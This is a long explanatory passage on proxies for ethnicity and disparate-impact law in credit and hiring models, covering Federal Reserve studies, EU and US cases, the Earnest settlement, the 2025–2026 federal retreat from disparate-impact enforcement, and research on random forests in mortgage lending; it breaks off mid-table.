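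The same shift appears in real loans, although the best illustration concerns sex rather than ethnicity. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, analysed about 79,000 car loans from a European bank. Women defaulted less often than men (1.3% against 1.8%). When they removed sex from the model, the weight on having a typically female occupation went from −0.51 to −0.61, where a negative weight means lower risk. Occupation was now partly standing in for sex.

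When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed sex from a lending model, its AUC on loans held back for testing stayed at about 0.89. The two models were interchangeable for the bank, but they accepted different people. If the bank had refused 60% of its unmarried applicants, the model that used sex would have rejected 45% of the women, and the model without it 54%. The features correlated with sex recovered only part of its effect. When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed those too, the model became significantly less accurate.

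### A test on 300,000 credit records

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board tested whether American credit scores contain proxies for race. They took a random national sample of 301,536 credit records from June 2003 and checked the same people again in December 2004. The economists knew the race or ethnicity of most people in the sample from Social Security records, which credit-scoring companies do not have. The credit bureau also supplied 312 ready-made characteristics for each person, such as the number of months since the last late payment.

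The economists imitated the industry's method of building a score. Their model predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind on an account over the next 18 months, using separate formulas for people with few accounts, people with clean records and people with serious past problems. Each formula used nine or ten of the 312 characteristics. The score gave a person's rank in the population on a scale from 0 to 100. White people averaged 54 and Black people 26.

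The economists then re-estimated the weights in two race-neutral ways. One used only white borrowers, so that race could not affect the weights. The other used all borrowers, with race as an additional variable, and then scored everyone as if they belonged to the same group. If some characteristic had been standing in for race to the disadvantage of Black borrowers, their scores should have risen, but they rose by 0.1 points or less. When the economists also reran the procedure for selecting characteristics on the race-neutral data, the average score for Black borrowers still moved by less than 0.2 points.

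A formula fitted without any Black borrowers gave Black borrowers almost exactly the scores they already had. The 28-point gap therefore came from characteristics that also predict late payment among white people, but this does not settle whether lenders should act on the gap.

Age gave a different result. The average age of a person's accounts helps to predict repayment, but it is also strongly correlated with the person's age. In the ordinary model, the weight for an account age typical of people over 62 was 0.72 higher than the weight for one typical of people under 30. In the age-neutral models, the difference was about 0.97. The ordinary model therefore gave too little weight to a long credit history, and correcting this raised the scores of people aged 62 and over by an average of 1.2 to 1.4 points. The economists found the direction of this change counterintuitive, since older people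 generally repay better. It is consistent with the formula above if older borrowers repay slightly less reliably than younger ones whose credit records are otherwise the same.

A feature can also put a minority at a disadvantage without being a proxy for anything. Recent immigrants tend to have short American credit histories, whatever their age. When the economists dropped the age of accounts from the formula for people with clean records, recent immigrants gained 5.7 points relative to people born in the United States. The feature's role as a proxy for age had slightly helped immigrants by weakening the penalty for a short history, and the age-neutral models lowered their average score by a further 0.6 to 0.7 points. The feature hurt them because it was a poor measure of their credit risk. Foreign-born borrowers repaid better on average than native-born borrowers with the same score, probably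 in part because American credit files leave out what they had borrowed and repaid abroad.

The economists recommended keeping account age in credit scores because the distortion by age was small and banning its use would make the scores much less accurate.

It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. The data are more than twenty years old, the economists tested a score they had built themselves, and all 312 characteristics came from credit files. Few of those characteristics had a correlation with race above 0.05. A model with thousands of features, some of them from shopping or phone records, has many more that could stand in for ethnicity.

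The method applies to other models more readily than the finding does. A lender could train any model on white borrowers alone and check whether other borrowers' scores change, without interpreting the model's weights. But a flexible model may predict poorly for combinations of features that are rare among white borrowers, so a change in scores would not always mean that the original model contained a proxy. Most American lenders outside the mortgage market also don't know their borrowers' ethnicity. Sandy and colleagues try to solve this by using the racial make-up of ZIP codes in a study of about 500,000 credit scores from North Carolina, but the make-up of an area is a crude measure of any one resident's race.

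### When many features jointly reveal ethnicity

Regulators have often tried to deal with proxies by inspecting a model's inputs. In 2019 the US housing department proposed letting lenders defend a model by showing that none of its inputs was a close substitute for a protected attribute, but it dropped this defence from its final rule the next year. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues that inspecting inputs fails with machine learning because information about ethnicity is spread across many features that look harmless individually.

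Her evidence comes from an imaginary lender that uses a well-known set of mortgage applications from Boston, containing mostly conventional data such as income and debts. Using only the other variables, she could predict whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90. She also writes that the loan file identified Black borrowers more accurately than their postcodes did. The printed AUCs, 0.79 for the loan file and 0.86 for the postcode, contradict this and look swapped, but both are far better than guessing.

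Gillis then removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it from the default model. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. She concludes that checking features one at a time for correlation with race misses what they reveal in combination. She adds that regulators couldn't draw up a reliable list of pure proxies, because nobody knows the causes of default well enough.

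Gillis shows that deleting a few suspicious inputs cannot guarantee a model free of proxies, but she does not show that the remaining gap comes from proxies. White and non-white applicants in the data differ in income and debts, so a gap would persist even if the model did not use ethnicity, directly or through proxies. She accepts that if race predicts default only because it is correlated with something else, such as wealth, a model that isn't given race will use signs of wealth and need not reconstruct race. Her default rates are also simulated. She had no repayment records, so she modelled which applications lenders had refused and scaled the results to published default rates. Any prejudice in the refusals would therefore appear in her data as risk.

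The main alternatives to her view would make input rules stricter. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, writing about insurance, suggest that companies should use only variables that a regulator has approved in advance. Robert Bartlett and colleagues propose an "input accountability test" for each variable. They split the variable into a part that predicts the legitimate target and a remainder, and exclude the variable if the remainder is correlated with a protected attribute. For example, an employer that needs strong workers could use a lifting test but could not select by height, because women are on average shorter than men of equal strength.

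Gillis objects that even traditional credit variables would be unlikely to pass. In the example of the 10,000 loans, 59% of the group B borrowers who repaid had moved house, compared with 10% in group A, so the lender would have to discard the feature even though it predicts default in both groups. She also objects that approved lists would tend to contain the variables lenders already use. Many people without a conventional credit history pay their rent on time, and a lender that could not use rent payments would go on refusing them.

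Gillis proposes that regulators test a model's results instead. They would avoid the hopeless task of sorting thousands of inputs, but they couldn't tell from a difference in results alone whether it came from a proxy or a real difference in risk. The race-neutral comparison that the Federal Reserve economists used can separate the two, at least roughly, for the model as a whole. Its main requirement is data on ethnicity, which the rules on inputs were partly meant to make unnecessary.

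### Proxies in American law

American law treats the deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court distinguished this from using a factor that merely correlates with a protected trait. The company had dismissed a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years' service required for a pension. Older workers are more likely to have long service, but the Court held that an employer who acts on years of service does not necessarily act on age. It would be different if the employer assumed that workers near their pension were old and dismissed them for that reason.

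This reasoning is hard to apply to machine learning, because when software picks 500 features out of 5,000, nobody has chosen any of them as a stand-in for ethnicity. The clearest violation would be a lender adding a feature because it wants fewer customers from some group. A lender that keeps a feature after its own tests show that it works only through ethnicity is in a weaker position than one that never knew, which gives lenders a reason not to run such tests. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, also warned against factors "so highly correlated with a prohibited basis" that they serve as proxies, in a 2005 article that Sandy and colleagues quote. The quoted passage includes no numerical threshold for that correlation.

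Lenders could once expect regulators to challenge an unintended proxy for ethnicity under ECOA as disparate impact. The CFPB has since removed that theory from Regulation B, so liability under ECOA now depends much more on whether the lender used the proxy deliberately.

### The Roma district and the Danish estates

The leading European case on proxies is *CHEZ* (C-83/14), decided in 2015. A Bulgarian power company had mounted the electricity meters in one district of the town of Dupnitsa six or seven metres up on pylons, where residents could not easily read them. Elsewhere it mounted them at about 1.7 metres. Most of the district's residents were Roma. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections, and its rule referred only to the district.

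The Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. It left that finding to the Bulgarian court but listed facts that supported it. The company had said in other proceedings that Roma made most of the illegal connections. It had offered no proof of the tampering, which it called common knowledge, and it had treated every household in the district alike, including those that had never tampered with a meter. If the practice was not direct discrimination, it could still be indirect, and the company would have to show that no less offensive method would have worked.

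A lender that gives applicants lower scores because of their postcode could face the same questions. Records of how its default rates vary by area would help its case, as would evidence that it also considers each applicant's own finances. Svea, the lender in the Finnish case, could offer neither when the tribunal rejected its practice of assigning points for place of residence.

In a Danish housing case (C-417/23), the Court looked more closely at the wording of the criterion itself. Danish law lists public housing estates that have social problems, such as high unemployment, and where more than half of the residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Estates that stay on the list for five years must reduce their public family housing to at most 40% of homes, and tenants can lose their leases as a result. An estate with the same social problems but fewer non-Western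 residents has no such obligation. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the law as ethnic discrimination.

Denmark replied that "non-Western" covers people of many ethnicities, an argument that resembles the Court's own reasoning about country of birth in *Jyske Finans*. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court, rejected that argument in February 2025. She argued that the group was united by the legislature's perception of its members as different from Westerners, and she considered the law direct discrimination. The Court ruled more cautiously in December 2025 that such a law may discriminate by ethnic origin, and left the Danish court to decide whether this one did so directly or indirectly. After that ruling, a European lender would be taking a serious risk if it used a neighbourhood's share of non-Western residents as a feature, even if the feature predicted default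 well.

### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025 Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, over features commonly described as proxies. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The company denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

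The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that, until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate of the college each applicant had attended. This rate is a government figure for the average rate of default associated with a college. According to the office's settlement with Earnest, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its use affected both approvals and interest rates, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points because of it. The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

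A college's default rate probably predicts repayment within each ethnic group, since it partly reflects what graduates earn, but it may also have been partly a proxy for ethnicity. The settlement contains no analysis that separates the two. The state didn't need one, because it alleged disparate impact rather than deliberate use of race. The stronger objection to the feature may be that it judged applicants by how other students had repaid, when a lender that refinances loans can look at an applicant's actual salary and payment record.

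The other feature was immigration status. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants without at least a green card (permanent residence) before assessing their ability to repay. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that an automatic refusal created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin. Earnest agreed to stop using both the college default rate and the automatic refusal, and to test its lending models for discrimination every year.

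Massachusetts relied partly on ECOA and partly on its own consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The CFPB's 2026 rule weakens the ECOA part of such a case but leaves the state law in place, so a lender whose features have unequal effects may still have to defend them there.

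## Neutral models with unequal results

A model without proxies can still reject applicants from one ethnic group much more often than those from another. The Federal Reserve economists' credit score, with its 28-point gap between white and Black people, could have that effect. Disparate impact law requires lenders and employers to justify such results, even if nobody intended them. Since April 2025, however, the federal government has been abandoning this doctrine, which leaves enforcement mostly to private plaintiffs and to states, such as Massachusetts in the Earnest case.

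### How a claim works

Suppose a call-centre company uses a blind model to decide whom to interview, and the model selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant could sue under Title VII. She would normally have to identify the part of the hiring process that causes the gap, which here is the model together with its cut-off. A general complaint that the company employs too few Black people would fail. But Title VII lets her challenge the whole process if she can show that its elements are inseparable, an exception that suits a model in which 500 features interact.

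The company then has to prove that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might show that, among people it hired earlier, those with higher scores got better ratings from their supervisors. A court could still object to the ratings, as the Supreme Court did in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). It rejected a company's study of its employment tests partly because the study compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, and nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging.

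Even if the company proves its case, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the company refuses to adopt. For example, a version of the model without the number of months in the last job might select 58% of white applicants and 53% of Black applicants, and predict ratings just as well. A computer search might find such a version, and a company that knew about it would struggle to justify keeping the old one. The outcome is less clear if the alternative predicts slightly worse, because Title VII does not state how much accuracy an employer must give up.

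### What the four-fifths ratio measures

The usual first measure of a gap is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, which in this example is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The company would have to select 48% of its Black applicants to reach that threshold. The Guidelines cover only employment, but lenders often use the same ratio to check their models.

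A ratio of 0.75 does not prove discrimination and may be due to chance. If the company had 20 applicants from each group, it selected 12 who were white and nine who were Black. Even if everyone had the same chance of selection, a gap of at least three people would arise by luck about 40% of the time. With 200 applicants from each group, the company selected 120 and 90, and a gap at least that large would arise by luck only about three times in 1,000. Courts therefore usually want a test of statistical significance as well. Neither the ratio nor the test shows why the gap exists. The Black applicants might have had lower typing scores, for example, which would help the company's justification.

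The ratio also depends heavily on the overall selection rate. A lender that approves 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.92, although it refuses Black applicants five times as often. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the test, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

A good final selection ratio doesn't excuse a bad one at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a state agency's written test, against 54% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects the individuals the test eliminated. The same reasoning would apply if an employer tried to offset a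 screening model's unequal results at the interview stage.

### From Duke Power to Texas housing

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had confined its Black employees in North Carolina to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it began requiring new employees in the other departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. Only 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school, compared with 34% of white men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

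After the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), an employer had only to offer evidence of a business reason, and the employees had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time and made employers prove their justification. The Act kept the rule that claimants must identify the specific practice causing the gap.

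An employer that tries to avoid a disparate-impact claim can end up committing disparate treatment. In 2003, 58% of white firefighters but only 32% of Black firefighters passed New Haven's exam for promotion to lieutenant, and the city threw out the results for fear of a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. Although the Black pass rate was only 0.54 times the white rate, the Court held that the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The city had no good evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job, or that it had turned down an equally valid alternative with a smaller racial gap. Justice Scalia agreed, and added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law was constitutional.

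The Court's last major ruling in favour of disparate impact was *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas organisation complained that Texas approved tax credits for low-income housing too often in mostly Black areas and too rarely in white suburbs. The Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it required "robust causality" between a policy and a disparity so that defendants would not adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. The organisation lost back in the trial court because it could not show which policy had caused the disparity.

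### Creditworthiness as the justification in lending

American courts took the lending version of this doctrine from employment law. If an employer's test has to measure fitness for the job, the natural counterpart for a lender is the likelihood of repayment. In 1976, when Congress added race to ECOA, a Senate committee report endorsed the "effects test" of *Griggs*, an older name for disparate impact, for lending. From 1977, Regulation B accordingly said that Congress had intended the test to apply to "a creditor's determination of creditworthiness", according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a borrowers' advocacy group.

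In *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank* (1997), a federal court in Illinois said that a lender must show a "manifest relationship" between its practice and creditworthiness. The bank had considered a business owner's criminal record when it refused him a loan, and it won the case.

The focus on creditworthiness gives a lender a good defence for using a feature that predicts default, even if it widens the gap between groups. A feature that predicts which customers will accept a high interest rate without shopping around is much harder to defend, because it may raise profits but has nothing to do with whether those customers repay. Borrowers used this argument to challenge the mark-ups that car dealers and mortgage brokers added to interest rates already adjusted for the borrower's risk. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal judge in Massachusetts let such a claim proceed.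 The official commentary on Regulation B used a broader phrase, "legitimate business need", so a lender could also cite other reasons, such as the cost of processing applications.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law also requires a lender or employer to justify a neutral practice with unequal effects, but it puts more of the burden on the defendant.

| Issue | Title VII | EU and UK law |
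|---|---|---|
| What the claimant proves | A particular practice causes a gap | A neutral criterion puts her ethnic group at a particular disadvantage |
| What the defendant proves | Job-relatedness and business necessity | A legitimate aim, pursued by proportionate means |
| Who deals with alternatives | The claimant, who must show a better one | The defendant, who must show that it needed this one |
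| Weighing of harm against benefit | No separate step | Part of the test |

The British case most relevant to machine learning is *Essop v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show a link between the test and the disadvantage, but did not have to explain it. A rejected applicant could therefore challenge a model even if nobody fully understands how it works. The employer could still show that a particular claimant had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up for the test.

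Neither EU nor UK law has a four-fifths rule. In *CHEZ*, the case about the electricity meters in the Roma district, the EU's Court of Justice said a disadvantage need not be especially serious or obvious to count.

Proportionality matters most when a fairer model is slightly less accurate. Suppose the call-centre company could narrow the gap between white and Black applicants from 15 percentage points to five, but the model's AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.69. An American claimant might lose because the alternative is not quite as effective. A British employer would have to convince the tribunal that it needed the extra 0.01 of AUC, and that the benefit outweighed the harm to the additional Black applicants it rejected. The Court of Appeal said in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) that cost alone is not enough, which could be a problem for a lender whose only defence is a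 small increase in profit.

### The federal withdrawal from lending cases

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law that includes such liability. The order's main argument was that businesses can protect themselves only by monitoring their results by race and adjusting their decisions accordingly, and that doing so is itself racial discrimination. *Ricci* shows that this is a real risk. But the order cannot repeal a statute, and courts do not have to follow it.

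The CFPB published its new version of Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. It states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog. Greenberg Traurig reports that 21 state attorneys general opposed the proposal.

Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a group. But if software selects postcodes because they predict default, the CFPB no longer considers this a violation, however large the gap in results between groups.

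The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against car dealers and many other non-bank lenders, voted 2–0 in August 2026 never to bring disparate-impact claims again. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, describes the decision as bringing the FTC into line with other federal agencies. The FTC also eased some obligations from three earlier settlements with car dealers and a former associate of one dealer. It will still pursue lenders for disparate treatment.

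The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* also criticizes the statistics behind such cases. It calls BISG, which estimates ethnicity from surname and address, "dodgy" and lists the four-fifths rule among other suspect methods. The CFPB's own test showed that BISG misclassifies many individuals. That is a reason to measure gaps carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a lender should have to justify them.

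### Does the credit statute cover disparate impact?

The argument for the CFPB's rule comes from *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court said that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII meets this test because it mentions practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act does because it forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. ECOA has no similar phrase. It forbids a creditor to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other attributes, which the CFPB reads as referring to the creditor's reasons.

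The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the federal government on the law, reached the same conclusion in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (12 June 2026). The FTC adds that some district courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but no appeals court has held that the Act permits them. It also quotes a legal scholar who supports such claims but concedes that they fail the test in *Inclusive Communities*.

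Opponents of the rule rely mainly on history. NCLC argues that regulators and courts accepted disparate-impact claims for 50 years, and that Congress amended ECOA several times without stopping them. The FTC replies that Congress had no settled interpretation to approve when it amended the Act in 2010. NCLC also says the Court interpreted the same words, "on the basis of", in *Griggs*. But the words in *Griggs* come from the Court's own summary of what Title VII forbids, so the case doesn't show how the Court would read them in a statute.

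A better argument for disparate impact rests on the 1976 Senate report. The FTC gives the report little weight because an earlier Congress wrote the ban on discrimination in 1974. But that ban did not cover race. The Congress that added race was the one whose Senate committee endorsed the effects test in the report, so on race the report is evidence of what the enacting Congress intended.

This may not be enough to win. The Supreme Court now relies much more on a statute's words than on committee reports, and it has become more hostile to liability for unequal results. Congress had amended a section of the Voting Rights Act to cover discriminatory results, but the Court limited that section in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. So the CFPB's reading would probably prevail there. Until the Court rules, lower-court judges can decide for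 themselves, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) held that they don't have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and ignored many of them, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so the change took effect as planned. The National Urban League filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in that case, according to Rouzer.

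A win for either side may not settle what ECOA means. If a judge sets aside the rule because the CFPB mishandled the comments, the old wording of Regulation B will return, but a lender could still argue that ECOA never supported it.

### What lenders still have to justify

A rejected borrower can sue under ECOA without an agency and can ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Mortgage lenders face a clearer risk because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and that ruling still applies. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it can't overrule the Court's reading of the Act.

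State law matters most for car loans, personal loans and credit cards. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in a letter, sent the day the CFPB published its rule, that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. Courts and agencies in Illinois have also allowed disparate-impact claims in credit cases, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects.

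*As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported on 3 September that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing. A bill passed there becomes law only if the governor signs it or does not veto it in time.

A lender with one national model can't easily apply a different legal standard to each state's customers. It will probably have to keep testing for disparate impact in the strictest states, although the results may now carry less risk elsewhere.

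### The narrower reading of Title VII

The federal government argues that almost any employer should be able to defeat a disparate-impact claim under Title VII. It can't argue that the statute omits such claims, because Congress added them in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) treats disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer would need to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that common requirements, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are job-related. The employee would have to prove that an alternative works equally well and costs no more.

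Under this reading, the call-centre company would almost certainly win if its model predicted ratings at all. A slightly less accurate version of the model would not help the applicant, even if its gap was much smaller.

The opinion fits the 1991 Act poorly. Congress made the employer prove that a practice is job related, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would presume it. The practices it lists as deserving this presumption include high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests, the two requirements Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The office answers that Duke Power had segregated its workforce and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect, so intentional discrimination was likely. That may well be true, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and still ruled against it.

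The office's rule on alternatives has a similar weakness. It relies on *Wards Cove*, although Congress told courts to use the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. In the office's favour, the passage it cites quotes an earlier Supreme Court opinion, from 1988, but only four justices joined the quoted part.

The opinion has persuaded federal agencies. However, it lacks the force of law, so courts can still hold employers liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The law firm expects employers to use the Justice Department's arguments in future cases.

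### Hiring after the federal withdrawal

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had already stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints before the June opinion, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In October 2026, it also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

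The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. It sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep using the Guidelines, the same article notes, but the US Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, has already removed them from its regulations. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the Guidelines impose 34 "essential" documentation requirements on an employer that wants to show a correlation between test scores and job performance. Without them, employers would have less paperwork but would be less sure what evidence a court will accept.

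Workers can still sue, but they lose an investigator that could demand an employer's records. A rejected applicant normally sees only her own result, but she needs everyone's to calculate a selection rate. The EEOC's plan to stop collecting workforce data on race would make this harder, although a commentator in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that employers also use such data to defend themselves.

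Some states have passed rules for hiring software. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly applied disparate-impact law to automated decision systems, and employers can use their testing for bias as evidence in their defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute.

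The leading private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for northern California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

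In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of their screening to its software. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability to continue. The ruling matters to any employer or software company that uses a shared model, because one claimant can challenge the model's effects across many employers at once.

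In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software put anyone at a disadvantage.

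The collective action in Mobley v. Workday covers age but not race. Age discrimination in employment has its own statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its June 2026 opinion. Mobley's race claim falls under Title VII, so Workday could use the opinion's arguments against that claim.

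## What adding ethnicity does to a credit model

A lender that obeys the ban on using ethnicity as an input loses whatever accuracy ethnicity would have added. Two studies of American loans found that this loss is tiny for borrowers as a whole. For Black borrowers, though, whether the model uses ethnicity can affect who gets a loan and at what price.

### Nine million mortgages

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2020), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They linked the race, ethnicity and income data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act to a second database of credit scores, loan terms and repayments. Their models predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within three years, which happened on only about 0.7% of the loans. They trained the models on 70% of the data and tested them on the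 rest.

The study compared three kinds of model. The simplest was a logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each feature a single weight. A more flexible version sorted incomes, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios into brackets and gave each bracket its own weight, so that risk could rise slowly over one range and quickly over another. The third was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up combinations of features, such as a low income together with a low credit score.

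| Model | AUC without race | AUC with race |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8522 | 0.8526 |
| Logistic regression with brackets | 0.8569 | 0.8573 |
| Random forest | 0.8634 | 0.8641 |

Out of 10,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the random forest ranks 8,634 correctly without race and 8,641 with it, a gain of seven. Replacing the bracketed regression with a random forest, without using race, raises the number of correctly ranked pairs by 65. A March 2020 draft of the study has slightly different AUCs, but the gains from race are similarly small, at 0.0005 in a simple model and 0.0008 in the random forest.

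These figures are consistent with race being correlated with default. Race can still add very little to a model if credit scores and the other features already contain most of the same information.

### Better algorithms and inferred race

Fuster and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a lender switches from regression to a random forest and neither model uses ethnicity. *Predictably unequal?*, a short summary of the study, reports that the switch lowered predicted risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

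One possible reason is that the random forest infers borrowers' race from their other features, which the economists call "triangulation" in an article for VoxEU. The other is that a flexible model describes the effect of ordinary features more accurately, and this happens to hurt some groups more.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose the risk of default is lowest for borrowers with moderate debts and rises towards both extremes, and that group B has more borrowers at the extremes. A model that can only fit a straight line will miss this pattern. A random forest can fit it, and will predict a higher risk for many people in group B even though their ethnicity has no effect of its own. Now suppose that debt has no effect at either extreme, but members of group B default more often for some unobserved reason. The random forest will again predict a higher risk at the extremes,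 this time because group B is overrepresented there.

To separate the explanations, the economists added race to the bracketed regression. If the random forest's advantage came mainly from inferring race, this should have produced most of the same gain. It produced about 6% of the gain, measured by AUC. Letting the effect of race vary with other features added 2%, and switching to the random forest added the remaining 92%. When the economists switched to the random forest first and added race last, race contributed about 10%.

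The split depends more on the order in which race and flexibility are added when the measure is the share of predicted defaults that actually occur. Race and its interactions with other features account for 31% of the improvement on this measure if added first, but race accounts for only 6% if added last. Flexibility accounts for most of the improvement in either order, and the version Fuster and colleagues published in 2022 also attributes the unequal effects mainly to flexibility.

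The economists then simulated a competitive market in which lenders charge just enough to break even and reject anyone whose risk no interest rate would cover. Switching to the random forest raised the approval rate from 77.7% to 79.3% for Black borrowers and from 90.3% to 91.1% for white borrowers. But the gap between the two groups' average interest rates grew from 0.105 to 0.15 percentage points. Rates also varied more among Black borrowers, with some paying much more than before and others less. A lender can therefore widen the racial gap in interest rates by adopting a better algorithm, even without information about race.

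### How AUC can miss a change in one group

AUC compares pairs of borrowers, and few of those pairs include anyone from a small group. A model that scores everyone in the group wrongly can therefore have almost the same AUC as one that scores them correctly.

Suppose a lender has made 10,000 loans, 9,000 to people in group A and 1,000 to people in group B. Its model sorts the borrowers into four risk bands of equal size. Each band has the same mix of the two groups, so the model's features are not proxies for ethnicity. Within every band, members of group B are two percentage points more likely to default than members of group A, for reasons the lender can't observe.

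| Risk band | Group A: share who default | Group B: share who default | Blind model's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 4.2% |
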